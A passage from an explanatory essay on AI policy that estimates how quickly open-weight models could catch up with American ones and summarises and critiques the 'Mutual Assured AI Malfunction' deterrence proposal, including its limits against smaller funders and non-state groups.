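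Epoch AI's figures give a rough idea of the difference. Open-weight models have been 8 points behind on average in 2026, so if American progress stopped and the followers advanced 14 points a year, they would catch up in about seven months. If half of their progress depended on new American models, they would need about fourteen months. Nobody knows the true fraction, but it would matter a great deal to a government considering a slowdown.

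Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a harsher response. They expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI, and they want states to deter such attempts by making this threat explicit. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. To keep deterrence stable, they suggest agreeing on clear steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

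The proposal depends on states noticing a dangerous project in time and judging it correctly. States can see a gigawatt data centre from space, but a project that relied on a better training method instead might look harmless. The reverse mistake could be worse, because a false rumour might lead a state to attack a project that was never close to the frontier. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly if the developer keeps copies of its weights and can rent chips elsewhere.

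Deterrence fits smaller funders poorly because a foundation or start-up that rents its chips shares a building with other customers, often in a country the attacker has no dispute with. For terrorists and other non-state groups, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on preventing them from obtaining the ingredients, by tracking advanced chips and protecting the weights of powerful models. This approach is much closer to existing export controls than to nuclear deterrence, and it works only for models whose weights nobody has published.
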